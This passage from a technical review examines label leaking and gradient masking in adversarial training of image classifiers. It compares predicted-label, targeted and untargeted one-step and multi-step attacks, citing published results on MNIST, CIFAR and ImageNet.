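Let $a$ be the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after an attack, and $b$ the share that it classifies correctly only after the attack. Adversarial accuracy is $a + b$. The true-label and predicted-label attacks give the same $a$, so switching between them can change only $b$.

Label leaking raises $b$. The predicted-label attack can't leak the true label of an image that the model misclassifies when clean, because it uses the model's wrong prediction instead. It can still correct some of these images by pushing the model away from that prediction. If it causes few errors on the other images, accuracy under attack can slightly exceed clean accuracy without any label leaking.

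The substitution also leaves most of the false robustness in place. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had 90.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The network misclassified 9.7% of the clean images, so those images can account for at most 9.7 points of its FGSM score, and $a$ is at least 85.4%. Its accuracy under the predicted-label attack would therefore have been at least 85.4% too. The suspicious rise above clean accuracy might have disappeared, but the network would still have looked robust despite its 0.0% accuracy under PGD.

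### What happens to training

When the model classifies a training image correctly, its predicted label is the true label, so the perturbation still comes from the true label. But a model that could identify the label behind every perturbation would only recover its own prediction for the clean image, so its accuracy under attack would match its clean accuracy, not exceed it.

In the toy model of label leaking, the model still misclassifies image A and classifies image B correctly under the predicted-label attack, so accuracy stays at 50%, as on the clean images. Yet a shorter step against the true label would make it misclassify both. Training with predicted-label attacks can therefore still favour a model on which the full step is harmless.

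Attacking the predicted label also gives up the attack on images that the model misclassifies. The min-max objective calls for the change that most raises the loss on the true label, but on these images the predicted-label attack may lower that loss. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that, strictly, adversarial examples exist only for images that the model already classifies correctly. Adversarial training still has to handle misclassified images, and there are many of them early in training. An untrained model with 1,000 classes misclassifies about 99.9% of images. Kurakin and colleagues reduced this problem by training on clean images for the first 10,000 updates.

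### An awkward result on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained a separate Inception v3 model with each of several one-step attacks. After 90,000 updates, they tested most of the models, including the four below, with ordinary true-label FGSM. The entropy-raising attack in the last column makes the model's predicted probabilities as even as possible, so it doesn't use the true label either.

| Test images | No attack in training | Trained on FGSM | Trained on predicted-label attack | Trained on entropy-raising attack |
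|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.8% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| FGSM, budget 2 | 40.7% | 79.3% | 43.2% | 62.8% |
| FGSM, budget 4 | 39.0% | 82.8% | 42.0% | 61.7% |
| FGSM, budget 8 | 37.9% | 85.3% | 40.9% | 59.5% |
| FGSM, budget 16 | 36.7% | 83.2% | 40.0% | 54.8% |

Training on attacks against the predicted label removed label leaking but also removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. The model gained only 2.5 to 3.3 points over one with no adversarial training, while models trained on targeted attacks reached about 73% at a budget of 2.

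A mismatch between the training and test attacks can't explain this. At a budget of 2, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 43.2%, so FGSM must have made the model misclassify at least 43% of the images it had classified correctly. On those images the predicted label is the true label, which makes FGSM and the predicted-label attack the same. So the model had not learned to resist its own training attack, at least on test images. When one-step training fails, the model usually does resist the training attack, but little else.

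The better result with the entropy-raising attack makes this stranger, because the two attacks are closely related. The entropy-raising attack gives logit $i$ the weight $-p_i(\log p_i + H)$, where $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is the entropy. For the misclassified image above, the weights are about $(0.16, -0.31, 0.15)$, compared with $(0.2, -0.3, 0.1)$ for the predicted-label attack. Both attacks push down the predicted class, but the entropy-raising attack gives unlikely classes a larger share of the upward push. This difference grows with 1,000 classes. In the earlier example, where the top class has probability 0.90 and the runner-up 0.02, the runner-up gets 20% of the upward push from the predicted-label attack and only 8% from the entropy-raising one. Perhaps spreading the push over more classes improves training, but that wouldn't explain why the model stayed so vulnerable to the predicted-label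 attack.

Kurakin and colleagues don't discuss the predicted-label result. They write that training on any one of these one-step methods was enough for robustness to all of them, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of about three points. A search for later work found no replication or explanation. The sampling error is only about 0.4 points, so chance in the test set doesn't explain the poor score, but a fault in this one training run could. A single unexplained result isn't enough to conclude that training on predicted labels always fails.

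### Predicted labels on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues got a very different result on MNIST. They trained several small networks for 12 epochs on predicted-label FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, using the predicted label to avoid label leaking. These networks learned to resist the one-step attack. Network A's error rate under FGSM was 2.2%, compared with 64.7% after ordinary training, and network C's was 3.7%, compared with 81.8%.

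However, the attack had lost most of its strength. The second column below shows the loss from a single step as a fraction of the loss from a strong multi-step attack, first on the ordinarily trained network and then on the adversarially trained one. The other columns show error rates for the adversarially trained network.

| Network | One-step share of the loss, before and after | FGSM | FGSM with a random start | Worst transferred FGSM |
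|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 17% → 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B (convolutional, input dropout) | 25% → 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% → 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C (convolutional) | 25% → 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D (fully connected) | 49% → 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

On every network except B with input dropout, taking a random step before FGSM caused many more errors than FGSM alone, as did perturbations from at least one other network. These are the same signs of a degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet, so choosing the predicted label did not prevent the problem.

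This is unsurprising because the networks' predictions were usually correct. After training, networks A, B and C misclassified about 1% of clean test digits, and D misclassified 2.6%. The predicted-label attack was therefore nearly the same as ordinary FGSM by the end of training.

Input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels during training, helped network B. Tramèr and colleagues think it works by making the training perturbations more varied. It slowed training and brought only marginal benefit when added to the other three networks. According to them, the attack kept more of its strength on network D because the function that network learned was close to linear, so a single gradient described it fairly well.

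These experiments provide less evidence about label leaking itself. Every network made more errors under FGSM than on clean digits, but this does not rule out leaking, because Goodfellow's MNIST classifier did too and still leaked 79 labels. Tramèr and colleagues also did not train matching networks with attacks on the true label, so their results do not show how much leaking the substitution prevented.

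### Leaking without true labels in training

In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay found that a model can show label leaking even if its training attack never receives the true label. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the one-step least-likely-class attack and budgets up to 16. Its accuracy under FGSM was 86.0% with a budget of 2 and 95.2% with a budget of 16, which was higher than its 92.3% accuracy on clean images. Multi-step attacks still worked, and PGD without a random start reduced accuracy to 9.2% with a budget of 4.

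This result shows that keeping the true label out of training is not enough, because the network could still benefit when a test attack used that label. FGSM did use it in this test, so the result is consistent with the idea that a leaked label must come from somewhere.

Na and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients of a 20-layer network trained the same way. They measured the correlation between the gradient at each clean image and the gradient at its FGSM image. For budgets between about 1 and 3, the average correlation was slightly negative, so moving farther in the original direction lowers the loss, as in the toy model once the slope has reversed. They also found that the gradient at the least-likely-class image stayed similar to the gradient at the FGSM image. Training on one attack would then also bend the loss along the other attack's path, and they conclude that label leaking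 can happen with any one-step training attack.

The explanation fits the dip at a budget of 2 and the high accuracy at 16, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlations are averages over 128 images and vary widely from image to image. Also, a reversed slope shows only that the loss has started to fall, not that it ends up below its value at the clean image.

Adding attacks from other networks had a much larger effect than leaving out the true label. When Na and colleagues mixed in perturbations from fixed, ordinarily trained networks, as in ensemble adversarial training, accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 16 was 72.9% instead of 95.2%. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.3%.

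### Attacking the whole predicted distribution

Kurakin and colleagues also suggested an attack that uses all of the model's predicted probabilities instead of just the top class. The idea comes from virtual adversarial training, a method developed by Miyato and colleagues. Let $q$ be the list of probabilities for the clean image. The attack holds $q$ fixed and looks for the change that moves the new probabilities as far from it as possible:

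$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\sum_k q_k \log p_k(x+\delta)$$

No label appears in this formula, so the attack also works on unlabelled images.

The weights on the logits are $p(x+\delta) - q$. At the clean image they are all zero because $p(x) = q$, so the attack needs a small random move before it can take its first step. If that move changes the probabilities from $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$ to $(0.21, 0.68, 0.11)$, the weights are $(0.01, -0.02, 0.01)$ and the attack pushes class 2 down. A different random move could reverse all three signs. So on a misclassified image, the attack may begin by correcting the mistake or by reinforcing it.

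TRADES, a common form of multi-step adversarial training, uses an attack of this kind. Its loss combines a term for accuracy on clean images with a term, weighted by $\beta$, for the distance between the clean and attacked predictions. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from the sum above only by a constant while $q$ is fixed. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a library of attacks, gives the random start as noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

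Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that even this attack can lose its strength during training. They compared two CIFAR-100 runs with the same settings and different random seeds:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

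Square Attack is a black-box attack, yet it did far more damage to the unstable model than PGD, which uses the model's gradients. This is a clear sign of gradient masking. With a batch size of 256, all ten runs were unstable at $\beta = 1$, seven of ten at $\beta = 3$, and none at $\beta = 6$.

In some epochs of an unstable run, the model was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones. Li and colleagues compare this with label leaking, but think the model had overfitted to the attack in a way that made its gradients useless, rather than learned a pattern. The misclassified-image example may explain the extra accuracy. An attack that moves the model away from its own predictions will correct some of its mistakes, and once the attack rarely changes correct predictions, those corrections can outnumber the new errors.

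The second term in TRADES has a related weakness in the weight update. It trains the model to give the attacked image the same prediction as the clean one, even when the clean prediction is wrong, as *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022) points out. The first term counteracts this by using the true label. TRADES still often does well in practice. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports higher robust accuracy with it than with ordinary adversarial training for most of the attack losses tested.

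### The default in attack libraries

Many people run FGSM through a library and may never choose the label themselves. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the label is an optional argument of the FGSM function, and if the user omits it, the function uses the model's predictions. According to the documentation, which cites Kurakin and colleagues' paper, this default is meant to avoid label leaking, and users should supply labels only if they want the attack to use the true ones.

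CleverHans' *attacks module*, in the library's older TensorFlow version, has the same default for FGSM and gives the same reason in almost the same words. If the user supplies neither a label nor a target, its attacks generally classify the input and use the predicted class as the label. The CleverHans source code then treats that label as a constant, so the gradient measures only how the pixels affect the loss on a fixed class.

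Two people can therefore get different FGSM scores for the same model if only one of them passes in the labels. The gap can be as large as the clean error rate, which was 23.4 points for the ImageNet model that leaked labels. The default also applies during training, so a training program that calls these functions without labels trains on the predicted-label attack, which Kurakin and colleagues recommended only for testing.

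## Does attacking toward another class prevent label leaking?

Attacking toward a random class or the least likely one also keeps the true label out of the attack. Kurakin and colleagues recommended this for single-step training. It seemed to work on ImageNet, but a model trained this way on CIFAR-10 leaked labels badly.

### Targeted training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 models on one-step targeted attacks and tested them with true-label FGSM, in the same set of runs as the predicted-label attack. The last row below is a control whose training perturbation moved each pixel up or down at random by the full budget.

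| Attack in training | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step toward a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Random noise | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

A model without adversarial training had 37.9% accuracy at a budget of 8. Training on either targeted attack doubled that, while training on noise lowered it slightly. The models trained on targeted attacks were also about 1.5 points more accurate on clean examples than the model trained on FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues based their recommendation on these results and used the least likely class in their main experiments.

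Neither targeted model was clearly more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. The random-target model scored 0.1 points higher under FGSM at a budget of 8, a difference of about 50 images out of 50,000 and well within the sampling error.

However, accuracy rose by more than 3 points between budgets of 2 and 8. Kurakin and colleagues blamed label leaking for similar rises in another test of a model trained on attacks toward the least likely class. The size of the rise gives their explanation some support, because leaked labels would raise accuracy more under FGSM, which uses the true label, than under the least-likely-class attack. When they tested two such models with that attack, accuracy rose by only 0.6 and 1.0 points over the same budgets. But those two models had trained for longer, and FGSM may overshoot nearby peaks in the loss more than the other attack does.

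The benefit was limited to one-step attacks. At a budget of 8, a model trained on attacks toward the least likely class had 23.5% accuracy against ten steps of untargeted PGD without a random start, slightly below an undefended model's 26.4%. Against ten steps toward the least likely class, the two models had 3.0% and 1.8% accuracy, respectively. Tramèr and colleagues, who found gradient masking in a model trained this way, also note that the attack addresses the inner maximisation only indirectly. Raising the probability of one wrong class usually raises the loss on the true class, but the attack does not maximise that loss directly.

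### Three attacks, with and without a random start

Wang and Zhang separated the effects of the target and the starting point. They trained six copies of a wide network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, using only attacked images. Each copy was trained with one of three one-step attacks, either with or without a random start. The test attacks below are untargeted and start from the clean image. For the last column, they computed FGSM perturbations on an undefended network.

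| Attack in training | Random start in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (FGSM) | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% | 84.3% |
| Untargeted (FGSM) | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 88.0% |
| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% | 88.2% |
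| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% | 87.1% |

Leaving the true label out of the training attack does not reliably prevent label leaking. Without a random start, the least-likely-class model misclassified about 740 of the 10,000 clean test images but only 210 of the FGSM images, so FGSM must have corrected at least 530 of the model's mistakes. Na and colleagues had found the same effect in a CIFAR-10 network trained on the least-likely-class attack, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

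Although the networks never trained on clean images, the transferred attack is evidence that their accuracy did not rise simply because the test images were altered by the right amount. The transferred FGSM perturbations were the same size and were also computed from the true label, but the FGSM-trained model's accuracy on them was 56.2%, almost the same as on clean images. Its accuracy rose to 99.1% only when the perturbations came from its own gradient. The increase also depended on the attack's starting point. When Wang and Zhang added a random start to the test attack, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 68.6% for the FGSM-trained model and from 97.9% to 86.2% for the least-likely-class model.

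The same change weakened the test attack against the three models trained with a random start, raising their accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Noise makes a single step less harmful to an ordinary model because it uses up part of the budget, but in a model that leaks labels, it apparently disrupts the pattern that helps the model.

It is harder to explain why the most-confusing-class model did so much better than the least-likely-class model without a random start. The most-confusing-class attack needs the true label to choose its target, and its perturbation is often close to FGSM's. If access to the true label caused leaking, this attack should have leaked more than the least-likely-class attack. It leaked less, with accuracy under FGSM about 16 points below clean accuracy. Wang and Zhang conclude that targeting the most confusing class helps prevent leaking, but they trained only one model with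 each recipe, and the most-confusing-class model may have avoided a collapse by chance.

A random start had a larger and more consistent effect than the choice of target. It raised accuracy under seven-step PGD from zero to 46.4% for untargeted training and from zero to 34.1% for training that targeted the least likely class, and it added 9 points when the target was the most confusing class. None of the models trained with a random start was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Untargeted training with a random start is essentially the method that Wong and colleagues made popular two years later.

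When training used a random start, targeting the most confusing class gave only slightly higher accuracy under strong tests than using the untargeted attack. Accuracy was 46.8% against 46.4% under seven steps of PGD, and 43.4% against 42.9% under twenty when the tests also had a random start. The gap was much larger under FGSM, at 62.6% against 55.8%. Because the advantage nearly disappeared when the attack took more steps, training on the most confusing class may have made the single-step attack a little less effective without making the model more robust.

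### Larger budgets

Wang and Zhang's remedy stopped working at larger budgets. When they trained on ImageNet with a budget of 16, one step toward the most confusing class led to severe label leaking and gradient masking, even with a random start. They saw similar problems at budgets of 12 and 16 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For ImageNet they switched to two steps of 8, which increased the computation needed for each training update.

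Kurakin and colleagues had also allowed budgets of up to 16 on ImageNet, without a random start, and did not see enough leaking to push accuracy on adversarial images above accuracy on clean ones. But their training was gentler, because every batch included clean images and most of the budgets were smaller. These differences could matter as much as the choice of target, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

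### Weak attacks and weak models

With a random start, the least-likely-class model was about 12 points less accurate under seven-step PGD than the other two. Wang and Zhang suspected that the attack was too weak to train on, and measured the strength of each one-step attack against all three models. In these tests, the attacks started from the clean image.

| Model, trained with a random start | FGSM | Toward the most confusing class | Toward the least likely class |
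|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 55.8% | 55.4% | 75.5% |
| Least likely class | 46.6% | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| Most confusing class | 62.6% | 63.9% | 80.1% |

The model trained with the least-likely-class attack lost about 21 points of accuracy from its clean level under that attack, and 45 under FGSM. Its training images were therefore much less harmful than those a one-step attack could have found. It was also the least accurate of the three models under the least-likely-class attack, so training on a stronger attack protected better against that attack than training on it did.

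*Gray-box Adversarial Training* uses the same reasoning to reject the advice of Kurakin and colleagues. It accepts that targeted attacks may reduce label leaking, but argues that a model can become robust only if training includes strong attacks. To find the strongest, it tested each finished network on one-step perturbations computed on copies of that network saved after every epoch of training. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network, FGSM lowered accuracy more than steps toward the least likely class or a random class over a wide range of perturbation budgets. FGSM was also the most harmful attack on networks trained with each of the three attacks. The results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST were similar, so the paper's training method kept untargeted FGSM.

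These experiments used small image datasets, however, and on undefended ImageNet models the least-likely-class attack was stronger than FGSM.

A stronger training attack also doesn't guarantee a more robust model. Without a random start, Wang and Zhang's FGSM training and their least-likely-class training both produced models with 0% accuracy under PGD, though the attacks differ in strength. In a separate experiment, they trained one model on seven PGD steps of size 2 and another on a weaker attack with two steps of size 8. The models had 47.2% and 46.2% accuracy, respectively, under 100-step PGD. A training attack has to be strong enough and also stay harmful as the weights change, and comparing attacks on finished models measures only strength.

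*Gray-box Adversarial Training* tries to meet the second requirement. During training, the program saves a copy of the network each time the loss drops by 0.2, until the loss falls below a set level. Every batch then contains some images attacked using the current weights and some attacked using a saved copy. The saved copies replace the fixed models in ensemble adversarial training, so the program doesn't have to train extra networks beforehand.

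The method improved worst-case accuracy, the lowest accuracy under perturbations from any saved copy. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 44.0% with ordinary FGSM training to 65.4% with a budget of 8, and from 18.6% to 67.4% with a budget of 16. The improved network was more accurate at a budget of 16 than at 8, which is label leaking by the paper's loose definition. The scores come from one-step attacks, so they can't show whether the network would resist PGD.

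### Changing the label as well as the image

Wang and Zhang's full method also alters the label used in the weight update. An ordinary label gives the true class a share of 1 and every other class 0. The method lowers the true class's share to $1-\epsilon_y$ and divides $\epsilon_y$ among the wrong classes in a way that makes the loss high. Label smoothing, a common way to make a model less confident, would divide it equally. In Wang and Zhang's method, a wrong class's share grows with $-\log p_k$, so the least likely class receives the most and the most confusing class almost nothing. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, the true class's share is nine times the largest share given to any wrong class.

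If a model gives three classes the probabilities $(0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$ and class 1 is the true class, the altered label is about $(0.899, 0.001, 0.100)$. The attack moves the image toward class 2, while the label moves toward class 3.

Wang and Zhang hoped that training on the altered labels would make the gradients smaller and the model harder to attack. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 43.4% to 55.3%, though plain label smoothing reached 53.3%, which is most of the gain. With longer training and a smaller training perturbation budget of 4, the full method reached 66.9% at a test budget of 8.

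Croce and Hein later re-measured two of Wang and Zhang's models with AutoAttack. The table compares these two with the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues and the model Wong and colleagues trained on FGSM with a random start. "Improved PGD" is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Model | Accuracy first reported | Improved PGD | AutoAttack |
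|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, first model | 58.6% | 59.1% | 29.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 66.9% | 69.6% | 26.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| Wong and colleagues | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% |

Wang and Zhang's first model lost about half of its reported robustness and their second lost about 60%, which put both well below the models they had appeared to beat. Improving only the attack's step sizes did not reveal this weakness. Attacks that used other objectives and aimed at several wrong classes in turn did reveal it, and each reduced accuracy to between 29% and 34%.

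Wang and Zhang thought they had ruled out gradient masking because transferred attacks did less harm than attacks computed on the model itself. But a white-box attack can be stronger than transferred attacks and still be far from the worst case. One of their own results gave reason to suspect this. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between the true class's logit and the largest wrong one lowered the best model's accuracy under a 100-step attack from 63.7% to 60.7%, though it made the attack slightly weaker against their copy of the model by Mądry and colleagues.

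The choice of target probably did not cause this failure. Both reported scores are far above the 43% that Wang and Zhang's most-confusing-class model with unaltered labels reached under 20-step PGD, so the gain that disappeared must have come mainly from something else in the method. The altered labels are the most likely source. Croce and Hein's results do not show how the model with unaltered labels would have performed under AutoAttack.

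### Naming the target in the training label

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, put the target itself into the training label. They attack an image with one step toward a random class $t$ and then train on

$$y_{\text{adv}} = (1-\epsilon)\,e_y + \epsilon\, e_t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget on a scale of 0 to 1. The program draws a new budget of at most 0.025 for each attack, about 6.4 on the usual scale, so the target gets no more than 2.5% of the label. A share this small trains the model to notice which class the perturbation favours while still giving the right answer.

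Laugros and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with both clean and attacked images in each batch, and compared five training methods on 10,000 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.3% |
| Untargeted FGSM | 65.8% |
| One step toward a random class | 68.3% |
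| Random class, with label smoothing | 67.1% |
| Random class, with the target in the label | 69.4% |

Switching from the true label to a random target recovered 2.5 of the 7.5 points lost to untargeted training, consistent with the smaller gain that Kurakin and colleagues saw on the full dataset. Naming the target in the label added 1.1 points, or about 110 images, which could be due to chance because each recipe was run only once.

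Laugros and colleagues suggest that targeted perturbations add patterns that are typical of the target class but invisible to people, so a label with only the true class partly contradicts the image. Label smoothing, which softens the label by the same amount without singling out the target class, lowered clean accuracy instead of raising it. This is some evidence for their view.

Laugros and colleagues accept Kurakin and colleagues' claim that targeted training prevents label leaking, and do not test for leaking. They do report robustness to multi-step attacks, measured as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. For the network trained with the target in the label, this ratio was 0.74 (about 51% accuracy) under ten PGD steps toward the least likely class, but only 0.10 (about 7%) under ten untargeted steps. Both attacks used a budget of about 10 on the usual scale, larger than any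 used in training. In the complete method, which also blends pairs of images, the untargeted ratio was 0.08 or 0.09. They acknowledge that training on FGSM gives poor protection against PGD and suggest replacing FGSM with a multi-step attack.

### What single-step methods use now

Recent work on single-step training mostly changes the attack's starting point, the step size or the training loss. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplements more than twenty fast methods and trains them under the same conditions. It sorts the methods into seven groups, none defined by the choice of target class, and describes none of the methods as targeted. The remedies that *SORA* reviews fall into similar groups.

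The table gives some of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 with AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Main change from plain FGSM training | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | Noise beyond the budget | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| FGSM-PGI | Start based on earlier gradients | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 min |
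| NuAT | Penalty on inconsistent predictions | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | Multi-step attack | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM no longer ends at zero robust accuracy here, because Pan and Yao average the weights during training and keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a run that collapses late can still yield a usable model. The random start is less dependable than it seemed in Wang and Zhang's single run. Its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM.

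Every method in the benchmark also trains with heavy label smoothing. Researchers therefore still use softened labels, the simpler half of Wang and Zhang's method, but they now check the results with stronger attacks.

At least some of the newest methods still attack the true label directly. Pan's 2026 method first moves each pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then takes a full-size step that raises the loss on the true label, and clips the total change to the budget. With a budget of 8, a pixel changes by 8 if its first move agrees with the gradient and by 4 if it disagrees, so all the variety comes from the random first move.

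*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* keeps each method's attack and changes only the loss used to update the weights. The new loss is an upper bound on the usual one, computed from the loss on the clean image and the change in the logits under attack. It raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0% but lowered random-start FGSM's from 43.3% to 38.5%. According to the paper, accuracy fell because random-start FGSM often produces poor or misleading perturbations, and the new loss smooths the model around them. The new loss apparently could not make up for a weak attack.

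Pan and Yao describe one method in the benchmark, LIET, as removing label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. It reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.1 points more than FGSM-PGI, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

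## Which kind of attack trains better models when it takes many steps?

Label leaking largely disappears when an attack takes many small steps, although large steps can still make multi-step training collapse. With small steps, the choice of target mainly affects how harmful the training images are, and so how robust the model becomes. Researchers mostly kept the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 but moved to random targets on ImageNet in 2018, more for testing reasons than for training ones.

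### Adversarial logit pairing

Kurakin and colleagues had gained no robustness from multi-step training on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried again with the same network, Inception v3, and a PGD attack with a random start. They used 53 GPUs for about six days and synchronized the weight updates across machines, because independent updates had led to poor convergence.

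Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, in both training and testing. They based this choice on advice about testing from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who said that accuracy under targeted attacks is more meaningful on ImageNet because untargeted attacks can succeed by confusing similar breeds of dog. Kannan and colleagues gave no separate argument that targeted attacks train better models.

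Multi-step training alone reached only 3.9% accuracy under the worst of the white-box attacks tested, which took at most ten steps with a budget of up to 16. Adding logit pairing, a penalty that grows with the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version, raised accuracy to 27.9%. Ordinary adversarial training gives both images the same label, but its loss doesn't indicate that one is a version of the other. On smaller datasets, accuracy rose much less with logit pairing, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN.

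### The criticism by Engstrom and colleagues

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 greatly lowered the model's accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps toward random target classes, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the target class on 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

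Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The attack therefore did not strictly refute the 27.9%, but it left little reason to trust a figure based on attacks of at most ten steps.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected that training on targeted attacks departs from the min-max objective. Writing $L(k)$ for the loss on class $k$ at the same attacked image, the losses on the true class and the target are related by

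$$L(y) = L(t) + (z_t - z_y).$$

A targeted attack reduces $L(t)$, the first term on the right, so it raises the loss on the true label only if the gap between the two logits grows by more than $L(t)$ falls.

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a panda a probability of 0.95 for "panda" and 0.0001 for "airplane", and an attack toward "airplane" changes these to 0.85 and 0.01. The target's probability has risen a hundredfold, its loss has fallen by 4.61, and the logit gap between the two classes has narrowed by 4.72. But the loss on "panda" has risen by only 0.11, to 0.16. If an attack toward "gibbon" could have lowered the probability of "panda" to 0.30, the loss on "panda" would have been 1.20. Training on the airplane version teaches the model to resist a change that barely raised its loss on the correct class.

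Athalye had helped write the advice about targeted testing, and he and his co-authors said it did not apply to adversarial training or to showing that a defence is secure. Forcing a particular wrong answer takes a stronger attack than causing any error, so a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that also resists untargeted attacks.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why the released model failed. The model had almost no accuracy under random targets either, so a mismatch between the training and test attacks can't be the cause. Plots of its loss suggest gradient masking. Close to the original images, the loss was sometimes lower and bumpier than that of an ordinarily trained network, and PGD still succeeded but needed more steps.

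### Feature denoising

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) still trained on random targets after the criticism, but with a much stronger attack, in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. Their PGD attack took 30 steps of size 1 with a budget of 16, toward a class drawn uniformly at random. It started from the clean image in a fifth of the batches and from a random point in the rest. Training used only attacked images and ran for 110 epochs, which took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs for a ResNet-152. They also used targeted attacks in their white-box tests, and said they did so to follow the common testing protocol.

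Xie and colleagues' main idea was to change the network's design. An adversarial image produces activity inside a network in regions that contain nothing relevant, and this activity looks like noise. They added four blocks to smooth it out. In the best version, the blocks replace each feature with a weighted average over all positions in the image. The table gives accuracy under PGD toward random targets.

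| Model | Clean | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The plain network used neither denoising nor logit pairing, yet it scored nearly twice the 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues had reported. A smaller plain network, ResNet-101, still reached 49.7% against a ten-step attack. The networks and many training details differ, but most of the progress evidently came from doing multi-step training well.

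In 2019, Gowal and colleagues described training against random targets with a budget of 16 as usual on ImageNet. They also tested both of these networks with their MultiTargeted attack, which tries several wrong classes in turn. Under this attack, the denoising network no longer had an advantage, although it still appeared to have one under ordinary untargeted PGD. They think the denoising network leaves fewer wrong classes within reach on each image, which is when untargeted PGD most often misses an error.

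### Random targets under an untargeted test

Wang and Zhang measured how far robustness to random targets carries over to untargeted attacks by comparing their own ImageNet models with a ResNet-152 from Xie and colleagues. The ResNet-152's accuracy on clean images and under ten random-target steps matches that of the plain network above, so the comparison doesn't involve denoising. Wang and Zhang trained their models with altered labels and two attack steps of size 8 toward the most confusing class. The budget was 16 in training and testing.

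| Model | Clean | Random target, 10 steps | Random target, 100 steps | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 17.1% | 7.3% |
| Wang and Zhang, ResNet-152 | 63.9% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 19.8% | 7.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, ResNet-50 | 58.9% | 45.8% | 24.5% | 14.9% | 4.0% |

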